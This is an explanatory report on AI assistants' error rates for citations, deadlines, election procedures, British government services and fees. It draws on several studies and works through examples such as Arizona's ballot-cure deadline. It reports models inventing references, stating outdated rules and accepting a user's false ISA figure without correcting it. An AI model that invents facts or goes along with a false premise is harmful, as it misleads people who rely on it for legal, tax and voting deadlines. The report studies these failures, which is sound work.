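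The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret. Nobody knows how many court documents people now write with AI, so the counts cannot give an error rate. Charlotin may also still find more decisions from recent months. Lawyers have had three years of embarrassing headlines as a reason to check their citations, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions new court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Fewer fake citations could therefore reach judges even if models invented as many as before.

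Testing the models directly avoids that difficulty. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same prompts and checked the references they produced. GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%. These are small, cheap models, but *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites another 2026 test, of 13 models, that found rates from 14% to 95%. The rate seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. Web search lowers it, but models with access to real search results still fabricated 3–13% of web addresses in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

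Invented references are far less common in published work, though the total is large. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match a database because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how often this happened before language models were widely used and counted only the later increase as hallucination. By August 2025 the increase was 0.27% of references in a large collection of biomedical journal articles and 1.91% in a collection of social science papers. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

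The singleton rate does not explain these errors well. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most papers and books appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because a neural network stores information less reliably than a database of titles does. A model can therefore get a fact wrong even though its training text repeated it, and this may apply to well-known deadlines too.

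### Numbers, dates and tax figures

Models also add numbers nobody requested. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title. Each also added a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007), when he had finished in 2001.

In a larger test, reported in their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question asks which years a particular man was vice president. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of the questions wrongly, Claude Opus 4.5 30%, GPT-5 44% and Grok 4 47%. Claude's figure is low partly because it declined to answer about a third of the questions.

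These percentages would be far too high as an estimate for everyday questions, because SimpleQA is full of obscure facts. It also was not designed around official rules. The results do show that strong models gave wrong answers to many questions when they could have abstained.

An assistant can get a tax bill wrong because it recalls a wrong figure, miscalculates, or both. Suppose the tax-free allowance has risen from £12,000 to £12,500 and the tax rate is 20%. An assistant that uses the old allowance but does the arithmetic correctly will overstate the bill by £100. A reader who did not know the new allowance would not spot the mistake even if the assistant showed its working. The wrong figure can also come from the user, as in the Which? test of ISA advice.

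### One deadline in four steps

Working out a deadline often takes both memory and calculation. Rules usually set a period, such as 90 days, and the assistant has to turn it into a date. To do that, it has to choose the rule, identify the event that starts the period, count the days and adjust for weekends and holidays.

Suppose an English authority refuses a grant in a letter dated Wednesday 27 May 2026, which arrives on Monday 1 June. In this made-up example, the applicant has 90 days to appeal, starting on the day after the letter arrives. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. The 90th day is Sunday 30 August, and Monday 31 August is a bank holiday in England, so the appeal is due on Tuesday 1 September.

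The table shows what happens if the assistant makes one mistake and gets everything else right.

| Step | Mistake | Deadline given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | Uses an old limit of 120 days | 29 September | Four weeks too late |
| Fix the starting event | Counts from the date on the letter | 25 August | A week too early |
| Count the days | Counts only working days | 6 October | Five weeks too late |
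| Adjust for holidays | Uses Scotland's bank holidays | 31 August | A day too early |

The mistakes in the first and third rows could lose the applicant the appeal. The other two would only make the applicant hurry, but the same kinds of mistake could just as easily make the applicant late. If the period ran from the date on the letter, an assistant that counted from the day the letter arrived would give a date that was too late. An applicant in Scotland would be a day late if the assistant used England's holidays.

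Small error rates add up over four steps. An assistant that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all four right only 81% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. At 99% per step, the figure is 96%. These figures are illustrative, and two mistakes occasionally cancel out. In the example, an assistant that misread "90 days" as "three months" would count from 1 June to 1 September and give the correct date.

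The steps also need different remedies. Counting is the easiest to fix, because the model can work through the calendar or pass the calculation to an ordinary program. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar improvement on the simpler task of counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and correctly found one.

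Careful reasoning does not help with the other three steps if the model lacks the facts. Whether the period starts when an official signs, posts or records a letter is as arbitrary as the length of the period. In Bowles's case, a federal judge got a similar calculation wrong even though he had the rule. The model may also need facts that only the user has, such as the day the letter arrived, and if it does not ask for them, it has to assume them.

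An answer that shows all four steps is easier to check than a date alone. The applicant may not know whether 90 days is correct, but will probably notice if the assistant counted from the wrong day.

### Who has a reason to notice

How far the evidence on citations applies to deadlines depends partly on who reads each. Opponents and judges have good reason to check citations, and opposing lawyers or the court's own investigation exposed the cases in Pfefferkorn's sample.

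Invented references can survive in scientific papers when readers could check them but have less reason to. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers with suspect references from their first online versions to publication in journals. The papers had passed through editors and in most cases reviewers, but 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there, even though each would have taken a minute or two to look up.

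An invented deadline can be harder for a court to detect than an invented citation, because the assistant gives it to someone in private. An Oregon tax case illustrates the difference. A family trust lost a tax concession for farmland in July 2024 and appealed well after the 90-day limit. Bloomberg Law's *Trust's Attorney Warned Against AI Use in Property Tax Appeal* (2025) reports that the court found a non-existent precedent in the trust's papers, concluded that AI had probably produced it, and warned the lawyer. The dates showed that the appeal was late, but a late appeal looks the same whether the lawyer was careless, the client was slow or an assistant gave them the wrong limit. Nothing in the report suggests that AI caused the delay.

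The falling number of fake citations is therefore weak evidence about deadlines. Better models probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the checks that courts have introduced catch only fake citations. Error rates measured in the laboratory also do not transfer directly to deadlines. A model can get the author, title, year or often the page number of a citation wrong, whereas a deadline may be a single number from a short list. On the other hand, most published works are mentioned more often in the training text than a local deadline is.

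### Asking the same question again

Someone without an official page to check might ask the assistant again, which is more likely to expose a random guess than an error the model has learned.

Ganesh and colleagues give an example of an inconsistent error and a consistent one, both from a medical test question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B changed its answer. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a further-trained version, kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Someone who asked each model only once would have seen the same mistake. The researchers also found that methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, so they tend to miss errors that a model repeats.

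Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test a version of asking again. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Model | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, after comparing two | Correct, one answer | Correct, after comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
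| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The comparison removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude. Claude had already declined many questions, possibly those on which its answers would have varied most, so more of its remaining errors may have been persistent. All four models also lost some correct answers, because a model sometimes gets a fact right once and wrong the next time.

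Asking again is probably less useful for deadlines than for birthdays. Two random guesses at a birthday will almost never match, but two guesses at a time limit often will, because a few periods are so common. Suppose a model that does not know a limit answers "30 days" 60% of the time, and "28 days" and "60 days" 20% of the time each. The chance that two independent answers agree is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

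so this pure guess would appear to confirm itself nearly half the time. Five identical answers would be much stronger evidence that the model was not guessing, since the chance of that is only about 8%. But an outdated limit could pass the same test.

How someone asks also matters. Within one conversation, the model generates its second answer from text that includes the first, so the two are not independent. In *Mata v. Avianca*, further requests to ChatGPT produced the text of the imaginary decisions. A new conversation is a better test, and so is a question that does not mention the earlier answer. "How long do I have to appeal?" lets the model produce a different limit, whereas "Is it definitely ten weeks?" supplies the figure the person wants to check.

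## How often AI assistants get official procedures wrong

Several groups have tested how often AI assistants give wrong answers about official rules, which error rates on birthdays and obscure trivia do not reliably show. Most of these tests took place in the United States before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Elections suit this kind of test because each state sets its own deadlines and document rules, officials publish them, and a voter who gets one wrong may lose the chance to vote.

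### Ten states, two languages

The most detailed test comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested the free versions of six models with web search switched on: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

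For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about procedure, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions on disputed subjects such as voting machine hacking. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish. This produced 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them about procedure.

Before marking the AI responses on procedure, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each question, with the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes a voter would need. A language model then flagged possible faults in each response, and a team of seven analysts gave the response one of four codes.

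| Code | Meaning | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate, specific and clear | Current, correct and complete for the question | 71% |
| 2. Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete | Correct at its core, but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away | 16% |
| 3. Outdated | Gives dates from an earlier election, or a rule that has since changed | 6% |
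| 4. Inaccurate | Contradicts the official rule, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact | 6% |

Code 2 makes this test stricter than most because it depends on what could happen to someone who relies on the answer. Some answers left out a detail that was merely useful. Others left out the deadline, or did not mention that a voter without identification could cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible.

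Outdated and inaccurate answers together made up 12% of answers in English and 18% in Spanish. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, and omissions accounted for nearly two thirds of the drop from English. The simple question about voting by mail got a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish, although Spanish answers overall were at least as long. Spanish speakers often got the main rule without the exceptions.

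GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish. In English, Gemini scored 84% and the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, DeepSeek fell to 40% and Muse Spark to 38%. A fifth of DeepSeek's English answers were outdated.

Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. It also gave 4 August for Arizona's primary, which the state had moved to 21 July. Several answers also wrongly suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

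Other errors made the rules stricter than they are. When asked what an absentee voter in Minnesota needs, models often gave the old rule that the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or over has been able to act as a witness. A voter who followed the old rule would still cast a valid ballot, but one who knew nobody in Minnesota might give up.

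The effect of an error can also depend on when someone reads it. Every model's answers in at least one language included the claim that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled against this in 2025. The mistake is harmless to someone who hasn't filled in the envelope yet, but someone who has already posted it undated may think their vote is lost.

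Models also did worse when a rule was only part of what the voter needed to know. Utah asks for a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Voters who don't know the rule exists can only ask broader questions. Across three such questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained the alternative.

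Models handled the leading questions better, rejecting the misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones and almost never endorsing it. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that this is because journalists have already debunked most of these claims. Few journalists write about procedural details such as how many days a voter has to correct a form.

The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the percentages are not a national average. They asked each question only once per model and language, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance. They tested every model except Muse Spark through a connection meant for software developers, and the public apps may have extra safeguards for election questions.

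### Why another test found no errors

States United put basic voting questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. In September and October 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 responses did.

Many of the error-free answers were incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. Only 39.4% of its answers mentioned the state's election website. The exception was the question about the nearest polling place, where 88.2% did, probably because ChatGPT could not name a polling place without the voter's address.

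The two studies disagree partly because they define errors differently. ISD's headline figure of 29% faulty answers in English includes omissions, which States United recorded separately. Excluding omissions, 12% of the answers in ISD's study were still outdated or inaccurate, compared with none in States United's.

Differences in the questions explain much of the rest. States United mostly asked how to register, when elections take place and how to vote by mail. ISD asked about these too, but also about problems such as missing the deadline to change an address after moving. The four ISD questions that produced especially many errors all involved an exception or a recent change in the rules. One was about Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, which the next section covers.

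The choice of states also mattered. Both studies included Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, but ISD tested seven more. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio, where the rules have many conditions.

States United also tested only products from OpenAI and Google, whose models did best in ISD's test. Of GPT-5.5's English answers, 89% were accurate and complete, so at most 11% were outdated or inaccurate. Some of the remaining 11% were probably just incomplete.

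Finally, at least 79 of the 402 responses contained nothing that could be wrong, because Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links in early February 2026. Even if the other 323 were all written answers, a true error rate of nearly 1% could still produce no errors among them. The fall from the first round is also hard to interpret, because that round covered six states and three questions, while the second covered three states and a wider range of questions.

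Both results can therefore be right. By early 2026, the most popular assistants rarely made false statements when answering basic questions about voting, but assistants in general still often failed on exceptions and recent changes.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports results from October 2026 for seven AI products. Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the research, and the researchers took the wording of their questions from common Google searches. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in ten, Copilot in one in four and Claude in one in three.

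The researchers also judged that 5.9% of the answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, gives an example of Claude listing registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

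Error rates are higher still for questions about election news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI's questions covered the news in general, so the figure does not show how often chatbots get a registration deadline wrong.

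Answers on procedure were much worse in early 2024. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a workshop where election officials and AI experts rated 130 answers from five models. Most of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. Four of the five models said that voter registration in Nevada closed weeks before the election, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. Francisco Aguilar, who ran Nevada's elections, pointed out that anyone who asked close to election day would never have voted. Those models are long out of date, and the test was too small and too different from later ones to measure a trend.

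### Questions about British government services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents CitizenQuery-UK, a test of 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on benefits, tax, immigration and 13 other areas. The pairs draw on 2,781 pages of the British government's website, gov.uk. A language model wrote the questions and the reference answers. It imitated the style of posts on forums such as Reddit and gave each question an imaginary asker with an age, income and region.

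The researchers tested 11 models, seven on 7,355 of the questions and the four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. The models answered from memory, without web search. Software then split each answer into separate claims, and a second step checked whether the reference answer supported each one.

The score, called F1@K, combines two measures. Let *K* be the number of facts in the reference answer, *N* the number of claims in the model's answer and *S* the number of those claims that the reference supports. Then

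precision = *S*/*N*

recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when an answer contains unsupported claims, and recall falls when it contains too few supported ones. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the reference answer for the carer in Leeds contains four facts: the carer must ask the DWP for a reconsideration first, do so within one month, wait for the notice, and then appeal to the tribunal. A model makes four claims, all correct except the deadline, which it gives as ten weeks. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so the answer scores 0.75. A longer answer makes ten claims, with the same false deadline and nine claims that repeat or expand on the three correct facts in ways the reference supports. Precision is 0.9, recall is 1 and the score is 0.95. The carer misses the deadline in either case. The score would also be 0.95 if the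 one false claim were about something trivial.

An answer can score low without containing false statements. The reference answers average about 500 characters, and a true claim that they don't cover counts as unsupported.

Without sample answers to imitate, the models had mean scores between 0.75 and 0.87, but the scores of individual answers varied widely. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored about 0.96 or more, but its mean was only 0.81. The published figures imply that the worst quarter of its answers averaged less than 0.5. A person who gets one of those answers cannot tell from the model's usual performance that it is poor.

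Models almost never declined to answer, with measured abstention rates from 0% to 1.4%. The software that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so the true rate for most models could be close to zero. Each question had an answer on gov.uk, so a model that had the facts did not need to abstain. But the many low scores show that models often answered when they lacked the facts.

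The Open Data Institute, which led the project, has published some of the wrong answers. One from Llama 3.1 8B stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, an unnecessary step that would cost the parent money. In an answer to a pregnant woman, Qwen3-32B listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland, where it isn't offered. The same model gave a small charity the standard deadline for personal tax returns without checking its legal form, which determines the return it has to file and when.

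Three people checked the same 100 of the test's question-and-answer pairs, less than half a percent of the total, so errors could remain in the rest. The reference answers also go out of date when the rules change, so a model that gives the new rule would lose marks.

The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 under test. It scored 0.84, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. It may also have scored long answers too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean score, 0.87, and made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference. If a reference contained ten facts, an answer with 27 claims would need about 21 supported claims to reach 0.87, which is possible only if many claims overlap or the judge accepts unsupported ones. However, the judge's verdicts were close to those of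 human reviewers in the researchers' own check of 100 outputs.

The scoring may also explain why shorter answers tended to score lower. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers, six made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute concludes that concise answers are less accurate, but the result is weak evidence against short answers because a model can lose marks under F1@K just by leaving out correct repetition.

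### Money and travel

In September 2025, Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools that people in Britain use. It published the results that November. Its experts gave Perplexity the highest overall score (71%), ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI the lowest (55%). These scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so they don't mean that ChatGPT got 36% of its answers wrong.

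Which? planted the false £25,000 ISA allowance in one of the 40 questions, and ChatGPT and Copilot failed to correct it. A test that uses only correct questions would miss this kind of failure. Models usually rejected the famous false claims in the leading questions of ISD's study, but a slightly wrong figure in an ordinary question is much harder to notice.

ChatGPT also said travel insurance was compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. According to Which?, that rule applies to people who travel on a visa, which UK residents don't need. Meta AI gave the wrong timings and amounts for flight-delay compensation.

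Which? found similar faults in 2026, when it asked five free tools 15 questions about personal finance. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended an advice service that no longer exists. When a question about insurance for existing medical conditions did not mention Britain, three tools gave information that did not apply there.

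Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in OpenAI's own tests with web search turned on. Both objections limit what the scores can show about overall accuracy, but they matter less for the individual errors. As in the election tests, the assistants gave outdated rules or rules that applied to someone else.

### Where errors are common and where nobody has counted

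Incomplete answers are the most common recorded fault of current assistants, making up 16% of English answers and roughly a quarter of Spanish ones in ISD's test. Assistants also commonly give outdated rules wherever the law has changed in the past two or three years. They repeatedly misapply rules when a question leaves out the country or the person's circumstances, though no study gives a rate for this.

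False answers to basic questions seem to be getting less common, at least in English and in the most popular products. The evidence is the States United study and the strong results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Such errors still occur, however, as when Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

No one knows how often assistants invent a rule outright. ISD coded answers as inaccurate if they invented a rule, contradicted the official rules in another way, or stated a conditional outcome as certain. Inventions therefore appeared in at most about 6% of its English answers, not counting any in answers it coded as outdated. If election questions are typical, a person is more likely to lose a right because of an outdated rule or a missing step than because of an invented deadline.

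Election questions may not be typical. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that officials, charities and journalists publish far more about elections than about less visible procedures, so assistants may do worse on a benefit appeal or a council grant. None of these studies gives an error rate for current assistants with web search on benefits, tax, immigration or court deadlines. CitizenQuery-UK covers most of these topics, but it only tests answers from memory, and its score does not separate a false deadline from a harmless slip. The election tests cover only English and Spanish, and ISD's testing used single questions, whereas many people explain their situation over several messages.

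The published results do not show how many of the wrong dates were too late, which is usually more harmful, and how many were too early.

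## What looking up sources corrects and what it leaves

All six models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election test could search the web, yet some still gave outdated rules. Retrieval grounding gives a model access to the current rule, but to use it the model has to search, find the right page, extract the relevant passage and apply it correctly to the person's case.

The carer in Leeds could get a wrong answer at any of these steps. A model that doesn't search may give the old rule that appeals go to the DWP. One that searches may find only the Scottish page with the 42-day limit. If it fetches both the right guide and an old forum post, it may take the deadline from the post. Even if it takes the right sentence from the guide, it may count the month from the day the letter arrived instead of the date on the letter. Google's 20-day limit for California appeals is a real rule taken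 out of context, which looks like a failure at the third step.

### Testing assistants on official pages

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, measured how often models fail at each step. They collected 576 official web pages from Canada, the United States and Australia, split equally among federal, state or provincial, and local government. The pages cover public safety, economic affairs, health and social protection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote multiple-choice questions from the pages, and 4,097 remained after two specialists checked each question against its page. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct. Some wrong options are copies of the real rule with a different deadline or threshold.

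Ten models answered all the questions. Each could run up to three rounds of searches and fetch up to ten pages. For comparison, five volunteers answered 150 of the questions with a search engine and no time limit.

The volunteers averaged 92.7%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3% on the full test and 77.3% on the volunteers' 150 questions, while the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 45.5%. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks and had unlimited time, so their average reflects what careful searching can achieve rather than how a typical person would do. The models date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

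The models scored 10 points higher on average when they could search than when they answered from memory. When the researchers instead ran each question through the search engine only once and gave the model the top three results, scores rose by less than a point. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from letting a model reword its search and try again.

Accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, even though most models searched more often on local questions. This fits the earlier point that local rules appear less often in training text, and suggests that searching only partly makes up for that shortage.

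### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

To find out why a model had failed, Liu and colleagues turned off its search, gave it the official page behind the question and asked again. They recorded a comprehension failure if the answer was still wrong. Otherwise, the model could evidently understand the page and something had gone wrong earlier, so they checked the log of the first attempt to see whether it had searched and which pages it had fetched.

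| Step | Name of the failure | What the test showed | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to search | Search bypass | The model never searched | 34.5% |
| Find the page | Retrieval failure | It searched but did not fetch the right page | 37.6% |
| Take the right passage | Grounding failure | It fetched the page and still answered wrongly | About 24% |
| Apply the passage | Comprehension failure | It answered wrongly even with only that page in front of it | 2–5%, depending on the model |

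The figure for grounding failures is what remains after subtracting the others. In 72.1% of the failures, the total of the first two rows, the model never received the right page.

Models differed widely from that average. Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 13.5% of questions, and it lacked the right page in 92.9% of its failures. DeepSeek V3.2 searched on almost every question and lacked the right page in 48.9% of its failures, so just over half of its wrong answers came after it had fetched that page. DeepSeek also scored lower overall than Gemini 3 Flash (51.1% versus 62.4%), so more frequent searching does not guarantee better answers.

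Models could save time by searching only when they need to, if they could tell when that was. Of the seven models that skipped enough searches to measure, six tended to skip them on questions they found easier. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 3.7 points lower on the questions it answered without searching than on the whole test with search turned off.

The labels are inexact. The researchers recorded a retrieval failure whenever the model missed one particular page, even if it had fetched another official page with the same rule and misread it. The second attempt was also easier than the first because the model had only one page to read, typically about 1,000 words long. Comprehension failures are probably more common when a model has ten pages that disagree.

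Liu and colleagues also distinguish a missing page from a gap in what the model knows. Search bypass that leads to a wrong answer involves both, since the model neither retrieved the page nor knew the rule. Retrieval could have filled the gap.

### What the scoring does to the figures

An answer in CIVI counts as correct only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one. This makes small error rates look large. Suppose a model judges each of the eight options separately and is right 97% of the time. The chance that it gets all eight right is

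0.97<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.78

which is almost exactly Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. By the same calculation, the volunteers were right about 99% of the time on each option. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a model that misunderstands a rule is likely to misjudge several options at once. But it shows that a score of 78% does not mean that 22% of a model's statements are false.

The strict rule makes sense because someone who brings four of the five required documents to an appointment may have to come back another day. However, it can also penalise an answer that would have served its reader well. One question asked when a child at secondary school in Australia can still qualify for a childcare subsidy. According to the official page, the child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 had the page and repeated both conditions correctly, but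 then chose the option "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" instead of the one for children of 13 or under. A parent who read the explanation would have learned the right rule.

Other features of the test make it easier than real use. The correct answer is always among the options, whereas a person who asks an assistant about a deadline provides no options. Every question concerns one specific jurisdiction, while the carer in Leeds mentioned neither a country nor a benefit. The test also does not score deadlines separately, so the results cannot show whether models do better or worse on dates than on fees or eligibility.

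### Arizona's five days

CIVI includes only questions that a single page can answer. Some rules take two pages to establish because one law temporarily overrides another, as with Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature problem on an early ballot.

If the signature on a ballot envelope does not match the one on file, election officials contact the voter, who has until a few days after the election to confirm the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this process, every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash said the deadline was five business days after the election, but for 2026 it was five calendar days.

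The election was on Tuesday 3 November 2026, and counting starts on the next day.

| Rule | Days counted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Five calendar days (correct for 2026) | Wed 4, Thu 5, Fri 6, Sat 7, Sun 8 | Sunday 8 November |
| Five business days | Wed 4, Thu 5, Fri 6, Mon 9, Tue 10 | Tuesday 10 November |

The models gave a date two days too late, which is more harmful than a date too early. A voter who learned of the problem on Thursday and planned to deal with it after the weekend would have lost their vote. The study tested answers and did not follow voters, so it does not show whether this happened to anyone.

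The wrong figure comes from an official source. The state's permanent rule, in the Arizona Legislature's *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system*, allows corrections until the fifth business day after an election that includes a federal office. A temporary rule overrides it near the end of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2785* (2024), a 29-page law mostly about recounts and ballots. Section 22 changes the limit to the fifth calendar day for such elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026. A September 2025 copy of the permanent rule's web page does not mention the exception.

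An assistant could therefore search, open the legislature's website, take the right sentence and count the days correctly, and still give the wrong date. To avoid this, it would have to check whether an exception exists. Telling it to rely on official pages would not help, because both documents are official. Telling it to use the newer one would not help either, because the page with the permanent rule looks like the current law and the exception dates from February 2024.

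Other pages could have misled it too. HeadCount's voter guide, *Voting in Arizona*, gives the fifth business day. So does Bureauify, a website with step-by-step instructions, just below a note that describes its source as "last checked 2026-06-26" with "strong" confidence. A summary of a 2026 bill from the Arizona House of Representatives describes a "signature curing deadline" of seven calendar days, but in the Legislature's text of the bill, officials have those seven days to check provisional ballots.

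The right answer was online when the researchers ran their test in June. Votebeat's *Arizona primary to move up 2 weeks under bipartisan legislation* (2026), published in February, explains that voters have five calendar days, changing to five business days from 2027. Later pages are clearer because they give specific dates. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26* (2026) applies the rule to the July primary, and the ACLU of Arizona's *Voting Rights and Elections* lists 8 November as the last day for the general election.

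De la Fuente and colleagues think the main problem in Arizona was that current information was hard to find. No model gave accurate and complete answers to more than 70% of the Arizona questions, and the best and worst models were only 23 points apart. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that some models handled complicated rules better than others. A stronger model would probably help more in Ohio, and a clearer official page would probably help more in Arizona.

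The old answer, "five business days", will also be correct again from 2027, and an assistant that has learned the 2026 rule will then give a date that is too early. An evaluator who wrote the reference answer in 2026 would have to change it.

Officials also make mistakes. Rossmann (2026), in *Clean Elections Commission Gives Voters Wrong Deadline for Early Voting*, reports that an Arizona state commission texted voters that early voting would end on Thursday 29 October, a day before the actual deadline. It texted a correction nearly two hours later, which it could do because it had the voters' phone numbers. Someone who reads a wrong date in a chatbot's answer and closes the window will usually not receive a correction.

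### Trusted collections and the open web

A public body can avoid unreliable websites by limiting its assistant to documents it has approved. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with open web search at Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was then preparing for a referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the EU.

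The same system, built on Google's Gemini models, answered 287 questions twice, once using the service's own articles and once using the open web. Five experts scored the quality of 449 of the answers and separately marked any cited source they considered unfit.

In 35% of the reviewed web answers (65 of 187), the experts objected to at least one source, almost always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the service's own articles far less often, and only because the articles, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013, had not been updated since. These articles often didn't cover questions about 2026, and the model then responded that it could not answer. With web search, it answered many more questions.

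Listing trusted websites in the model's instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Readers would have had trouble spotting the weak sources, because web answers that read well and addressed the question were no more likely to rely on good sources.

An untrustworthy source, such as a blog, can still report a filing date correctly, and the experts were judging political and historical questions more than deadlines. The study is therefore better evidence about which sources assistants use than about how often they get procedures wrong.

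The age of the collection matters more for procedures than for history. An article from 2012 on how the EU began may still be accurate, but a carer following a benefits guide from 2012 would send the appeal to the DWP. An approved collection protects people from outdated rules only if someone removes or corrects each page when the rule changes. When the collection lacks a page, the system also has to decline to answer, as the Icelandic system did, rather than rely on the model's memory.

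### Checking figures with ordinary code

Software can also check an answer after the model has written it. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes a system that does this for fees on the website of Tlaxcala, a Mexican state. The site covers 1,143 procedures and lists the cost, required documents, office, opening hours and other details for each.

The system uses a language model as little as possible. During eight weeks in early 2026, it handled 380 queries. It answered 262 by filling in a fixed template from the records. For another 78, it either asked the person to choose between procedures or declined because it had no suitable record. A small language model wrote the remaining 40 answers.

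Ordinary code then picked out every amount of money in the model's answer and looked for it in the record. If *N*(*y*) is the set of amounts in the answer *y*, and *N*(*d*) is the set in the record *d*, the answer passes when

*N*(*y*) ⊆ *N*(*d*)

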